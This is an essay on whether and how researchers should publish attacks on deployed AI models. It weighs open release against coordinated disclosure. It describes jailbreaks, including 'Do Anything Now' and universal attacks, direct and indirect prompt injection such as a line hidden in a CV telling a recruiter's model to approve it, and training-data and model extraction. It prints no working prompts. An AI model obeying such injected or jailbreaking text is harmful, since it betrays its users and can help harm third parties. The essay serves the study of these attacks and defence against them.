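# Publishing attacks on deployed AI systems: the disclosure debate and the spread of attacks into downstream products

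## Attacks on deployed AI models and how software flaws are reported

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models that people use through a chat window or through other firms' software. People outside these companies regularly find ways to make the deployed systems break their makers' rules, leak data or obey a stranger's instructions. The disclosure debate is about whether, when and in how much detail a well-meaning finder should publish such an attack.

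A researcher who finds an attack on a deployed AI model can publish the full method immediately, report it to the developer (the company that trains and serves the model) and wait until it has had time to respond, or announce that the attack exists but withhold the working details. They can also do nothing, which *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), a handbook from the CERT Coordination Center, the oldest body in the field, accepts as reasonable in many situations. The handbook reduces the process to two questions, "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?", which the finder repeats until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". These decisions can have serious consequences. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank analysis, reports of an attack on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 led the US Commerce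 Department to bar all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic then closed it to the public.

### The kinds of attack

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some of them. These refusals are one safeguard. Developers also add monitoring, limits on who gets access, and classifiers, which are smaller models that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous.

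A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past the limits its developer set. Typically, the attacker adds other text around a forbidden request, and the model answers instead of refusing. A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a handful, such as getting a single chorus from a model that normally declines to print song lyrics. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so the same added text produces the lyrics, a film script and most other things the developer ruled out. CNAS gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a block of text from ChatGPT's early days that users could attach to almost any question.

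Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from the instructions of the application it serves. A firm that builds on a model usually writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as to act as a concise financial assistant. The firm's software then combines the system prompt with the user's input and any documents the task requires. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many security problems to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. In direct prompt injection, the user types the offending text, as when a visitor to a car dealer's website tells the sales assistant to answer only in limericks. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material that the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example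 of a job applicant who, without access to the recruiter's system, hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

Other attacks extract information from a model. Training-data extraction makes the model repeat passages it learned from, such as a private person's email address that once appeared on a web page. According to NIST, these attacks work better the more the attacker already knows, and their results are not always reliable, since a model may attach a real address to the wrong person. Model extraction targets the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. NIST cites work that sent many queries to commercial language models and used the replies to work out the width of an internal layer and, up to some mathematical ambiguity, one layer of parameters. NIST also reports a finding that a whole model cannot be copied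 exactly, so an attacker has to aim for a substitute that performs about as well. Even partial knowledge of a model's internals can help someone mount stronger attacks later.

### Who is attacked, and who is trusted

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, as Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained in a blog post. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces the definitions, which distinguish the two by how an application assembles its prompt. Prompt injection exploits a program that joins text its builder trusts to untrusted text, and it can't happen without that joining. Jailbreaking is persuading a model to ignore its own safety training.

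In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the target is the developer's limits on the model. Any harm is likely to fall on third parties. In a direct injection, the user is also the attacker, but the target is the business that built the application and expected the model to follow its instructions. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim. For example, a recruiter may trust software that passes a CV to a model, which then follows instructions the candidate put in the CV.

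Jailbreaking and prompt injection can overlap. A user can inject a jailbreak into an application and override both the builder's instructions and the model developer's limits. Official classifications have also changed. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy classed jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, whereas the 2025 edition puts both under direct prompting attacks. The distinction is still useful because it affects who can act on a report. Jailbreaks are mainly for the model developer to address, while an injection may require work by the developer, the firm that built the application, or both.

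### One model behind many products

That firm usually reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model run by its developer. A shop that wants an AI assistant on its website usually pays for API access rather than training its own model. When a customer types a question, the shop's software sends it to the developer's computers along with the shop's instructions, then shows the reply under the shop's name. Websites, apps and agents (programs that let a model take actions such as sending email) that work this way are downstream products.

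NIST says a small number of models support a wide range of applications. A weakness in one model can therefore affect people who have never heard of its developer. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns of flaws replicated across dozens of products and services. Each product may also add its own vulnerabilities through the private data it handles or through plugins, which connect a model to other software.

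A company that runs software as a service can often change it for most customers quickly, without waiting for each of them to install an update, but outsiders cannot see what changed. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) observe in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that users of a closed API cannot easily tell which version they are using, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem once the developer has dealt with it.

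### The quarrel over disclosure

Researchers and software companies were arguing about how to disclose flaws long before language models existed. Full disclosure means publishing a flaw in detail without waiting for a fix. Its supporters, many of them security practitioners, held that publicity forced companies to act and that people could not protect systems against flaws they did not know about. Software companies and emergency response teams wanted flaws reported to them privately before publication.

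*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) treats this debate as an instance of dual use, in which the same knowledge or tools can serve both harm and protection. A published account of a flaw helps both the people who fix it and the people who exploit it, and its author cannot control who reads it. The life sciences developed controls for "dual-use research of concern" to manage research that someone could use for biological warfare. Under the same approach, a review board would assess the riskiest security research before publication.

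Governments also tried export law, amending the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on the export of arms and dual-use goods, in 2013 to cover intrusion software. Researchers, bug-bounty platforms and large vendors protested that the rule would hinder ordinary work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to implement it as first written, and negotiators later narrowed its scope. Happe and colleagues also see a limit to the comparison with biology, because the high cost of setting up a laboratory keeps out many would-be abusers, while an off-the-shelf language model costs very little.

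Most of the software world settled on coordinated disclosure as a compromise. The person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it, then waits an agreed time before publishing. Many people call this responsible disclosure, which implies that other approaches are irresponsible. Parts of it are now law. The United States requires its federal civilian agencies to publish a policy for receiving reports, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts a similar duty on suppliers.

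### CERT/CC

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, is the institution most closely tied to the compromise. In November 1988 a self-spreading program written by Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, spread out of control across the early internet. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, responded by forming a Computer Emergency Response Team, which APRICOT's *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center* describes as a focal point for internet users' security concerns. The centre has coordinated reports ever since. It identifies the vendors a reported flaw affects, puts them in touch with the finder and with each other, and then publishes a note. Its reporting platform is now called VINCE. In 2023 the institute began work on a separate AI Security Incident Response Team, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share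 Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* calls the first of its kind.

After nearly three decades of coordinating reports of software flaws, the CERT Coordination Center concluded that many disclosure questions have no single right answer. Machine learning makes these questions harder, as one of the centre's own cases shows. It published a vulnerability note warning that attackers can craft inputs that fool classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. The centre had no obvious party to notify, because the method's inventors had not deployed it and nobody had a list of the companies using it.

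### Embargoes, numbers and promises

AI companies have borrowed some of the vocabulary that goes with these customs. A vulnerability disclosure programme is a company's published rules and channel for receiving reports. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, gives current official advice on running one. It advises companies to let anyone report, keep the scope of permitted testing wide, and avoid blanket secrecy agreements and silent fixes, which are repairs a vendor ships without mentioning the flaw.

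An embargo is an agreed period in which a reported flaw stays private, to allow time for a fix and for testing. But the agencies acknowledge that attackers may find the same flaw independently during the embargo, and that each additional party told about it could leak it.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a catalogue number for one publicly known vulnerability. MITRE, a US non-profit, has managed the catalogue since 1999 and authorises other organisations, many of them vendors, to issue numbers for products they are responsible for. Vendors, customers and journalists can use the number to make sure they are discussing the same flaw. Most entries also have a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, which rates severity from 0 to 10.

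The CVE catalogue accepts only vulnerabilities, which it defines as weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to read or alter data without permission or to knock a system out of service. A biased answer does not obviously qualify. Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed a broader term, "flaw", for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. In early 2024 they knew of only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems themselves, as distinct from the ordinary software around them.

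A bug bounty pays for accepted reports. Safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. For many researchers it matters more than money, because anti-hacking law can apply even to people who probe someone else's system with good intentions. Under the sample wording in the CISA guidance, the company treats good-faith research as authorised, undertakes not to "recommend or pursue legal action", and promises to make that authorisation known if a third party sues. These promises bind only the company that makes them, so a third party can still sue.

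### An ordinary report, from discovery to advisory

In a hypothetical but typical case, a researcher notices that the search box of a payroll program passes whatever users type straight to the database, which may run it as a command. Security researchers have known about this kind of flaw, called SQL injection, for nearly thirty years. The researcher tests just enough to confirm the flaw, without copying or changing any records.

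The vendor's website has a file, security.txt, that gives an address for reports and links to the disclosure policy. The researcher sends a summary of the flaw, the smallest demonstration that proves it exists, and an estimate of the damage an attacker could do. CISA suggests that the vendor reply within two to three business days. It also recommends keeping this channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or accidentally disclose it.

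The vendor's security staff reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and agree an embargo with the researcher. The programmers then write the fix using parameterised queries, a well-understood remedy that keeps commands separate from typed text. David C explains that the database can then never read the input as an instruction. The researcher checks the fix, the programmers look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product, and the vendor assigns a CVE identifier.

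On the agreed day, the vendor releases the update and an advisory. The advisory lists the affected versions, the flaw's cause and severity score, and the steps customers should take. It also states whether anyone has exploited the flaw and, with the researcher's permission, credits them. Customers still have to install the update, and some will take months.

If the vendor had never replied, the researcher could have gone to a coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA. Under the policy in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to reach an unresponsive vendor, whether or not a patch exists. The prospect of publication gives slow vendors a reason to respond.

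### Where AI models strain the customs

The payroll case went smoothly because the flaw was in identifiable code, everyone agreed that it was a flaw, and one vendor owned the code. A model's behaviour comes from training data rather than from lines that a programmer can look up and correct. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, patches for machine-learning systems often fix a flaw only partly. Users and developers expect a model to make some mistakes, so there is no clear line between a bug and an answer that somebody merely did not want. Attacks also transfer between models, so a method found on one company's model may work on its competitors' models, and the finder may not know how many developers to tell.

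## The case for publishing attacks openly

Some researchers think that, for many AI flaws, delaying publication as coordinated disclosure requires achieves nothing. Nicholas Carlini, who has spent years breaking published defences for machine-learning models, makes this argument most fully in *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024). He places flaws on a spectrum from easily patched to practically unpatchable. His extreme case is a hypothetical break in AES, a widely used cipher. Engineers could replace the cipher, but anyone who had already downloaded encrypted files could read them, and the longer the finder kept quiet, the more people would encrypt files with the broken cipher. Carlini concludes that the less patchable a flaw is, the more its finder should favour publishing immediately.

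### The 2023 release

The best-known open release of a jailbreak came in July 2023 with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper showed that attacks generated automatically against small open models also worked on commercial ones. If one success in several attempts was enough, the attacks worked on 86.6% of harmful test requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to Google's PaLM-2, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Anthropic's Claude 2.

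Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Their disclosure statement includes no dates and no mention of an agreed embargo. They then released the paper, the code and some example attack prompts, but cut detailed dangerous instructions from the chatbot answers they printed. For the project's website, they picked examples they judged relatively harmless.

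In their ethics statement, they defend releasing the research "in full". They argue that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would have found them. People were also sharing handwritten jailbreaks widely, so they judged that publication would add little harm "for the time being". They were right about the sharing. That April, Fortune (2023) had reported on Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could submit jailbreak prompts, try other people's and vote on which worked best.

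Wang, Zou and colleagues also wanted to warn people before developers turned chatbots into agents. In their lecture slides on the work, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, they wrote that a chatbot saying mean things did little harm "at this point", but that autonomous agents built on the same models would be "pretty scary". Agents are now ordinary products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. These developments support the warning, but they also mean that a researcher releasing an attack today can't simply assume, as in 2023, that it will do little harm.

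Zou and colleagues expected their exact prompts to stop working but doubted that anyone could fix the underlying weakness. Attacks of this general type have continued to appear. *TAO-Attack* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, presents a newer automated method and releases its code. Its three-sentence ethics statement does not mention telling any developer. Universal jailbreaks have also persisted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite one that got help with cyberattacks from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques.

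### Checking other people's defences

A company can say that its safeguards withstood testing, but outsiders can check this only if they know what the tests were. The best evidence that outside checking matters predates commercial chatbots. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences against inputs designed to fool a classifier. Almost all of the original papers had included attacks tailored to their own defence, but Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen with simpler ones.

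Defenders had often reused an attack that beat some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that attack papers were partly to blame, because they typically showed only the final, successful attack and left out how the attackers found it and what they tried that failed. So Tramèr and colleagues published their whole process for each defence they attacked, and all their code. Before publishing, they contacted the researchers who had built the defences, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

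This is a good argument for publishing more than a headline result. But these were research defences, so releasing the code probably put few people at risk. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a retrospective from the Zou team's company, Gray Swan, describes how the stakes rose once millions of people could type whatever they liked into a model trained to refuse some requests.

Developers can also use published attacks to improve their defences. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes a public jailbreak benchmark, calls training models on known jailbreak prompts a promising way to make them more robust. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, warns that developers may learn to block the published examples without getting better at stopping new ones. It recommends keeping exact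 prompts and code private while letting authorised auditors and trusted reviewers inspect them. This would address much of the argument that publication is needed for scrutiny, provided that the developer does not choose the reviewers.

A related argument for open publication is that it lets others reproduce the results. If each team tests its own attack in its own way, nobody can tell whether models are becoming safer or the tests are becoming easier. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) addresses this by turning published jailbreak papers into runnable modules and testing them all under the same conditions. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which attacks models that handle images as well as text, covers only three models and proposes no defence. It argues that quick disclosure with reproducible code helps the safety community more than a comprehensive study six months later.

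### Conference rules

Some academic conferences make openness a condition of publication. USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, which governs one of the leading computer-security conferences, requires authors to share their datasets, scripts and source code publicly and permanently. Those who do not comply face immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance. For the 2026 conference, USENIX also required authors to make this material available during review.

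Authors can ask for an exception on ethical grounds, but they still have to share whatever they safely can. USENIX's examples include zero-day exploits, which target flaws that have no fix yet. According to USENIX's *Submission instructions*, reviewers decide whether the reason for withholding something is good enough. Authors could also request an embargo on the paper itself, but USENIX set every embargo to end on 12 August 2026, the conference's opening day, even if a vendor had not finished its fix.

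A researcher with a jailbreak that still works can therefore publish at USENIX without releasing it, but has to justify withholding it. Other conferences are less strict. IEEE S&P only "strongly encouraged" authors to share for its 2027 meeting. The 2026 paper template for ACM CCS, another large security conference, has one section for open science and another for ethics, where authors can discuss disclosure.

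### Pressure and warning

Supporters of open release also expect publicity to make companies act. Much of their evidence concerns private reports that got little or no response. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) says its authors reported a jailbreak to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again in May, and got no meaningful feedback. They then emailed individual Anthropic researchers, one of whom answered and promised to pass the report on. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

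These cases show that private reporting can fail, but not that publication works better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give one example of outside pressure apparently changing a company's behaviour. Anthropic opened a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks after the US government's intervention over Claude Fable 5, while reports about chemical and biological weapons still went through a closed programme with non-disclosure agreements. But that pressure came from a government, so it isn't much evidence about what a lone researcher achieves by posting a working prompt.

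The argument from pressure is also hard to reconcile with Carlini's. Publicity can't produce a fix for a flaw that has none, and Carlini's rule for fixable flaws is to give the developer time. The two arguments are compatible mainly where pressure leads a company to do something other than repair the model, such as adding a classifier, keeping the model away from sensitive tasks or setting up a proper channel for reports.

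People who rely on a system also benefit from knowing its weaknesses, whatever the company does. Carlini helped break Glaze, a tool that adds subtle noise to artists' images to spoil them for AI training. Artists cannot recall images they have already posted, so with each day of silence, more of them would have trusted a protection that did not work. He and his co-authors sent the Glaze team a draft to check for errors but did not wait for a patch. But when he was a student and found a flaw in Berkeley's enrolment system that would have let him alter other students' records, he kept it to himself for four years. Publishing the flaw would have made it trivial to exploit, and the students could not have switched to another system.

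A warning is most useful to those who can act on it. A company choosing a chatbot, for example, can buy a different product or keep confidential files away from this one. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) defends publication "rather than obscurity" on these grounds, arguing that silence would leave practitioners unaware of threats that determined attackers could find for themselves. The researchers released their benchmark and evaluation code, though anyone can download the models they attacked, and they ask others who find flaws with these tools to follow coordinated disclosure. To choose a chatbot, the company needs to know that an attack exists, how often it works and what it exposes, but it seldom needs the prompt itself.

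### Jailbreakers on social media

Outside universities, some jailbreakers publish within hours of a model's release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. VentureBeat reported that by 2:29 that afternoon, a pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Prompter had posted a working prompt on X. Anyone could paste it into ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it.

In an interview with VentureBeat, Pliny hoped that jailbreaks would show people what AI can really do and convince them that guardrails are "relatively fruitless endeavors". Pliny also appealed to transparency and freedom of information, and called public disclosure "a public service" that does part of the companies' job for them. Pliny had more personal motives too, including an intense dislike of being told no, and described each new jailbreak as a personal victory over well-funded opponents. PsyPost describes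 a similar mix of play, ethics and improvisation in its report on research interviews with 28 people who attack language models.

By December 2025 Pliny belonged to BT6, a group of 28 hackers. On the Latent Space podcast *Jailbreaking AGI*, Pliny and a colleague, John V, said the group is not interested in work if it cannot release the data openly. Pliny did not take part in an earlier $30,000 Anthropic bounty because of a dispute that was partly over a demand for open data. The two consider guardrails "security theater" because freely available models follow close behind the restricted ones, and they think security work belongs in the wider system around a model.

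This position is more radical than that of Zou and colleagues, who wanted their work to lead to more reliable safeguards. Publishing a way around guardrails does no harm if they protect nobody, but the evidence that they protect nobody is thin. Pliny's own experience also does not support the argument that public attacks pressure companies into fixing flaws. Pliny told VentureBeat that, to their knowledge, no company had ever fully patched one of their jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words would get a blocked prompt working again. By that account, about nine months of very public attacks had not produced a lasting repair.

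### Helping attackers first

The main objection to open release is that a working technique for a live system helps attackers before it helps anyone else. An attacker can use a posted prompt within minutes, while the developer has to reproduce the problem, build a countermeasure and check that it does not block legitimate requests. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want much more disclosure than companies now allow, say that a powerful jailbreak is not safe to post openly, because people could use it to extract dangerous information before a patch. Advance notice to the developer does not always prevent this. When the Zou paper came out, Willison reported in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that he had tried one of its published prompts on ChatGPT and it worked exactly as described.

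Supporters of open publication usually argue that attackers already have what they need. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* notes that the code for most jailbreaking attacks is already public. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of published attacks, argues that a clear overview helps defenders more than it helps adversaries who would read several dozen papers anyway. This is probably right for skilled and patient attackers.

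The argument is less convincing for everyone else. *Jailbreak Foundry* acknowledges that saving people the engineering work may make misuse easier, even though every method it includes was already public. *ADVERSA* (2026) did not report its jailbreaks to any developer because the general approaches were widely known, but it kept the exact prompts private because they could help attackers without adding much for researchers. Happe and colleagues suggest a test for hacking tools that also suits this case. If a tool helps misuse significantly more than it helps defence, its makers should withhold it, even though that goes against the hacker community's tradition of full disclosure.

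Carlini largely accepts the objection when a flaw can be fixed. He argues for immediate publication only when waiting would do nothing but add victims. When he and his colleagues found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, they gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing. They also let OpenAI fix an interface that had allowed them to copy part of a model, and then published because they expected others to find the same method.

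That description fits a broken cipher better than it fits a jailbreak. If AES were broken, most of the damage would come from encrypted files that other people already had. A jailbreak can do new harm each time someone uses it, and a developer who cannot fix the underlying weakness may still be able to block the particular prompt.

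## The case for telling the developer first

If researchers tell a developer about a jailbreak before publishing it, the developer can block the known prompts in the meantime, even if it cannot fix the weakness behind them. Advocates of coordinated disclosure for AI want researchers to give developers this time and then publish.

### How it would work

Disclosing a flaw in an AI model involves the same steps as disclosing the one in the payroll program: a report, an acknowledgement, reproduction, a fix, notice to others affected, and publication. Most of these steps take more work for the model. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a company's chatbot to help write malicious software in about 30 of every 100 attempts.

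The researcher starts by writing a report. Longpre and Appel propose a standard form for this in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The researcher uses it to identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, list the policies it violates, and add tags that help the company set priorities. For flaws in a model's answers, Longpre and Appel also want figures on how often the bad answer appears, so this researcher would give the 30% success rate and the method used to measure it.

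The company then acknowledges the report. Longpre and Appel want a dedicated reporting page where researchers can stay anonymous and still answer questions while the company investigates. They complain that many companies offer only an email address, which does not allow this.

Next, the company's staff try to reproduce the flaw. In the payroll program, one success was enough to confirm it. A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so staff have to repeat the test, ideally on the version the researcher used. They also have to decide whether the behaviour counts as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is valuable.

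The developer may fix a reported flaw with a new classifier, further training or a change to the API. Cattell and colleagues want companies to keep the reported examples and retest them automatically, because a flaw that disappears from one version of a model can return in a later one.

Because attacks transfer between models, the researcher or a coordinator also warns other developers and the firms that host the model or build products on it. The researcher publishes on the agreed date, perhaps without the exact prompts.

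### Training data from ChatGPT

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, followed most of these steps in 2023. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), they describe extracting more than 10,000 passages of ChatGPT's training data for about $200 in API fees. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained memorised personal details such as email addresses, names and birthdays.

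The paper and the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, give these dates:

- 11 July 2023: Milad Nasr, while working on a different paper, noticed that ChatGPT responded very strangely to one unusual kind of request.
- 31 July: The team matched long stretches of the output to a public collection of training data and realised what they had found.
- Early August: Several other researchers came across the same behaviour, but did not realise that the text was training data.
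- 30 August: The team sent OpenAI a draft of the paper.
- 28 November: After 90 days, the team published.

The researchers reported the ChatGPT flaw only to OpenAI because it did not work on any other commercial model they had tried. They had also measured how much several open models had memorised, so they sent early drafts to the makers of those models, which included LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral. In the paper, they explained the method and printed 100 of the longest passages they had recovered, because they believed it was by then safe to share the finding.

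Telling the developer first seems to have protected people using ChatGPT itself. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* describes an attempt to repeat the attack, which ChatGPT refused. But Microsoft also served a version of GPT-3.5 on its Azure cloud. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes a reporter's test of that version, in which the flaw apparently still worked. The developer's fix therefore did not protect everyone, which is why advocates of this approach treat notifying others affected as a separate step.

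The case also shows the risk of waiting. The team took 50 days to report the flaw, 30 of them after they understood it, and then kept it private for another 90. During that time, other people already knew half of what the team had discovered. As far as the team could tell, nobody worked out the rest before the paper appeared, but in August they could not have known that nobody would.

### Part of a production model

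A few months later, some of the same researchers used a similar process for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which describes a model extraction attack on OpenAI's commercial models. For under $20, the attack recovered the whole final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, up to a mathematical ambiguity. It also recovered the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had kept secret and which gives a rough idea of the model's size.

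The team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline:

- 2020: The researchers thought of the method but saw no interesting use for it.
- October 2023: They realised that it would work on the APIs of commercial language models.
- November 2023: They built a working demonstration.
- December 2023: They notified the companies.
- About 90 days later: Google changed its API.
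- 3 March 2024: OpenAI changed its API too.
- Later in March 2024: The team published.

The researchers notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular ones that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything from its models, and deleted the data after OpenAI confirmed that the results were correct.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" withheld more than the ChatGPT paper had. It gave the widths of three older models, which OpenAI was retiring, but left out the GPT-3.5 Turbo figures at OpenAI's request. The researchers also chose not to extract the full final layer of the newer models, and published only an estimate of what it would cost.

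Google and OpenAI responded by limiting customers' ability to use two optional API settings together, which made the attack considerably more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered one of the two settings, so its models were not vulnerable. Removing that setting would have been a simpler defence, but Carlini and colleagues point out that it has legitimate uses, such as controlling what a model writes. A company may need part of the embargo to find a change that its paying customers will accept.

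Both companies made their changes only around the end of the 90 days. They may have needed that long, or they may have acted because publication was close. If the deadline prompted them, private notice worked partly because the researchers were going to publish anyway.

These researchers' unusually close ties to AI companies are another reason for caution. Many of them worked at Google DeepMind, and one of the paper's authors was at OpenAI. The two cases show that coordinated disclosure of an AI flaw can work when both sides cooperate and the company has something practical to change, but they are weak evidence of how a company would treat researchers without such ties.

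### Anthropic and its rivals

A flaw that a developer finds in its own model may also affect its competitors' models. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, published on 2 April 2024, described a jailbreak that exploited the very long inputs newer models could accept. It worked on models from Anthropic and other companies. Before publishing, Anthropic confidentially shared the details with researchers at universities and rival companies.

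When Anthropic published, it had only a partial defence and was still working on others. Training the model to refuse such attacks just meant that the attacker needed a longer input. Screening and altering the input before it reached the model worked better, and in one test cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing the method. It wanted other researchers to help find a solution, and it hoped to encourage developers to share such flaws with each other. The method was also so simple that somebody else would probably find it soon or already had. Anthropic did not think that the models of the time posed truly catastrophic risks, so it thought it better to work on the problem before more dangerous models arrived.

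Sharing the flaw with rivals went further than the usual practice of telling the vendor, and it made sense because the flaw affected a whole industry. But Anthropic did not say how much notice the other companies got or whether they had defences ready, so outsiders cannot judge how much the notice helped. Its last reason was also temporary. Anthropic itself expected that future models might pose catastrophic risks, and a developer that found a similar jailbreak for such a model could not use the same argument.

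### Who decides what counts

In all three cases, the people involved agreed there was a flaw. When a software vendor rejects a report, the researcher can usually only go public and argue the case there. Cattell and colleagues think this works badly for AI. If someone says a model is biased, for example, the public cannot easily tell whether the evidence is sound or the examples were hand-picked. The vendor may be the only one with the data to check, and it has an interest in the answer.

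An alternative, coordinated flaw disclosure, relies on a model card, a document in which the vendor states what the model is for and which problems it does not cover. For example, the maker of an image generator might promise pictures that are suitable for children and free of demographic bias. Anyone who finds that the model produces pictures that don't meet this description can report a flaw, even if no attacker has broken into anything.

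The vendor first checks whether the examples support the report, and then whether the behaviour violates the card. If it rejects the report at either stage, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which can inspect confidential data that the vendor would not show the researcher. If the panel sides with the researcher, the vendor must start working on the problem.

However, the vendor still writes the card, and Cattell and colleagues would let it exclude known problems that it cannot fix, or does not intend to fix, within a year. One of their sample exclusions covers prompt injection in a model sold without protections. A company could use such exclusions to rule out its most embarrassing flaws in advance. The proposal partly addresses this in two ways. Once enough customers use a model for some purpose, that purpose becomes part of the card even if the vendor didn't plan for it.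 The panel can also decide that a harmful flaw in a common use deserves publication even though the card does not cover it.

The following year, a larger group made a broader proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Besides standard reports, they wanted broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure for passing reports on. The 34 authors came from software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy, and included Carlini, despite his case for publishing unpatchable flaws immediately.

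Many existing bug bounties accept only security flaws, but Longpre and Appel want the proposed programmes to cover safety and trustworthiness too. Researchers also need legal protection because a company's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a strict reading could rule out much ordinary testing. The proposed safe harbour would protect researchers unless the company had evidence that they had broken its testing rules.

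The shared infrastructure would centre on a new body, the AI Disclosure Coordination Center. A researcher who finds a flaw in a widely used model cannot list every company that depends on it, so the centre would take the report and pass it to the affected developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the embargo and handle requests to extend it. CERT/CC does similar work for ordinary software.

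According to the CISA guidance, every additional organisation that receives a report could leak the flaw. A working jailbreak may be just a piece of text that someone can forward. The centre would therefore have to decide who needs the working prompt and who needs only a warning.

Some contributors worked at Google and Microsoft, which would have to run such programmes, so the proposal had some support inside the industry it was meant to change. Others worked at HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run the kind of reporting platforms that Longpre and Appel recommend and would presumably gain business from the proposal.

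### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Broad programmes raise the question of whether flaws as different as a tendency to flatter users and a leak of their private data should get the same treatment. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has separate rules for the two kinds, which its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, calls behavioural flaws and security vulnerabilities.

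The policy follows AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent testing of AI systems. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. With a published policy, a developer knows the terms before testing starts, and an evaluator will find it harder to make private exceptions for a company it wants to please.

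Under Transluce's definition, a security vulnerability must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also meaningfully increase what malicious people can do and let them cause concrete harm in the near term. Finally, it must have a specific and feasible technical fix. This definition covers most traditional software flaws and a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks.

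In these cases, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If the flaw is likely to transfer, Transluce may also tell other developers and the companies that host the affected systems.

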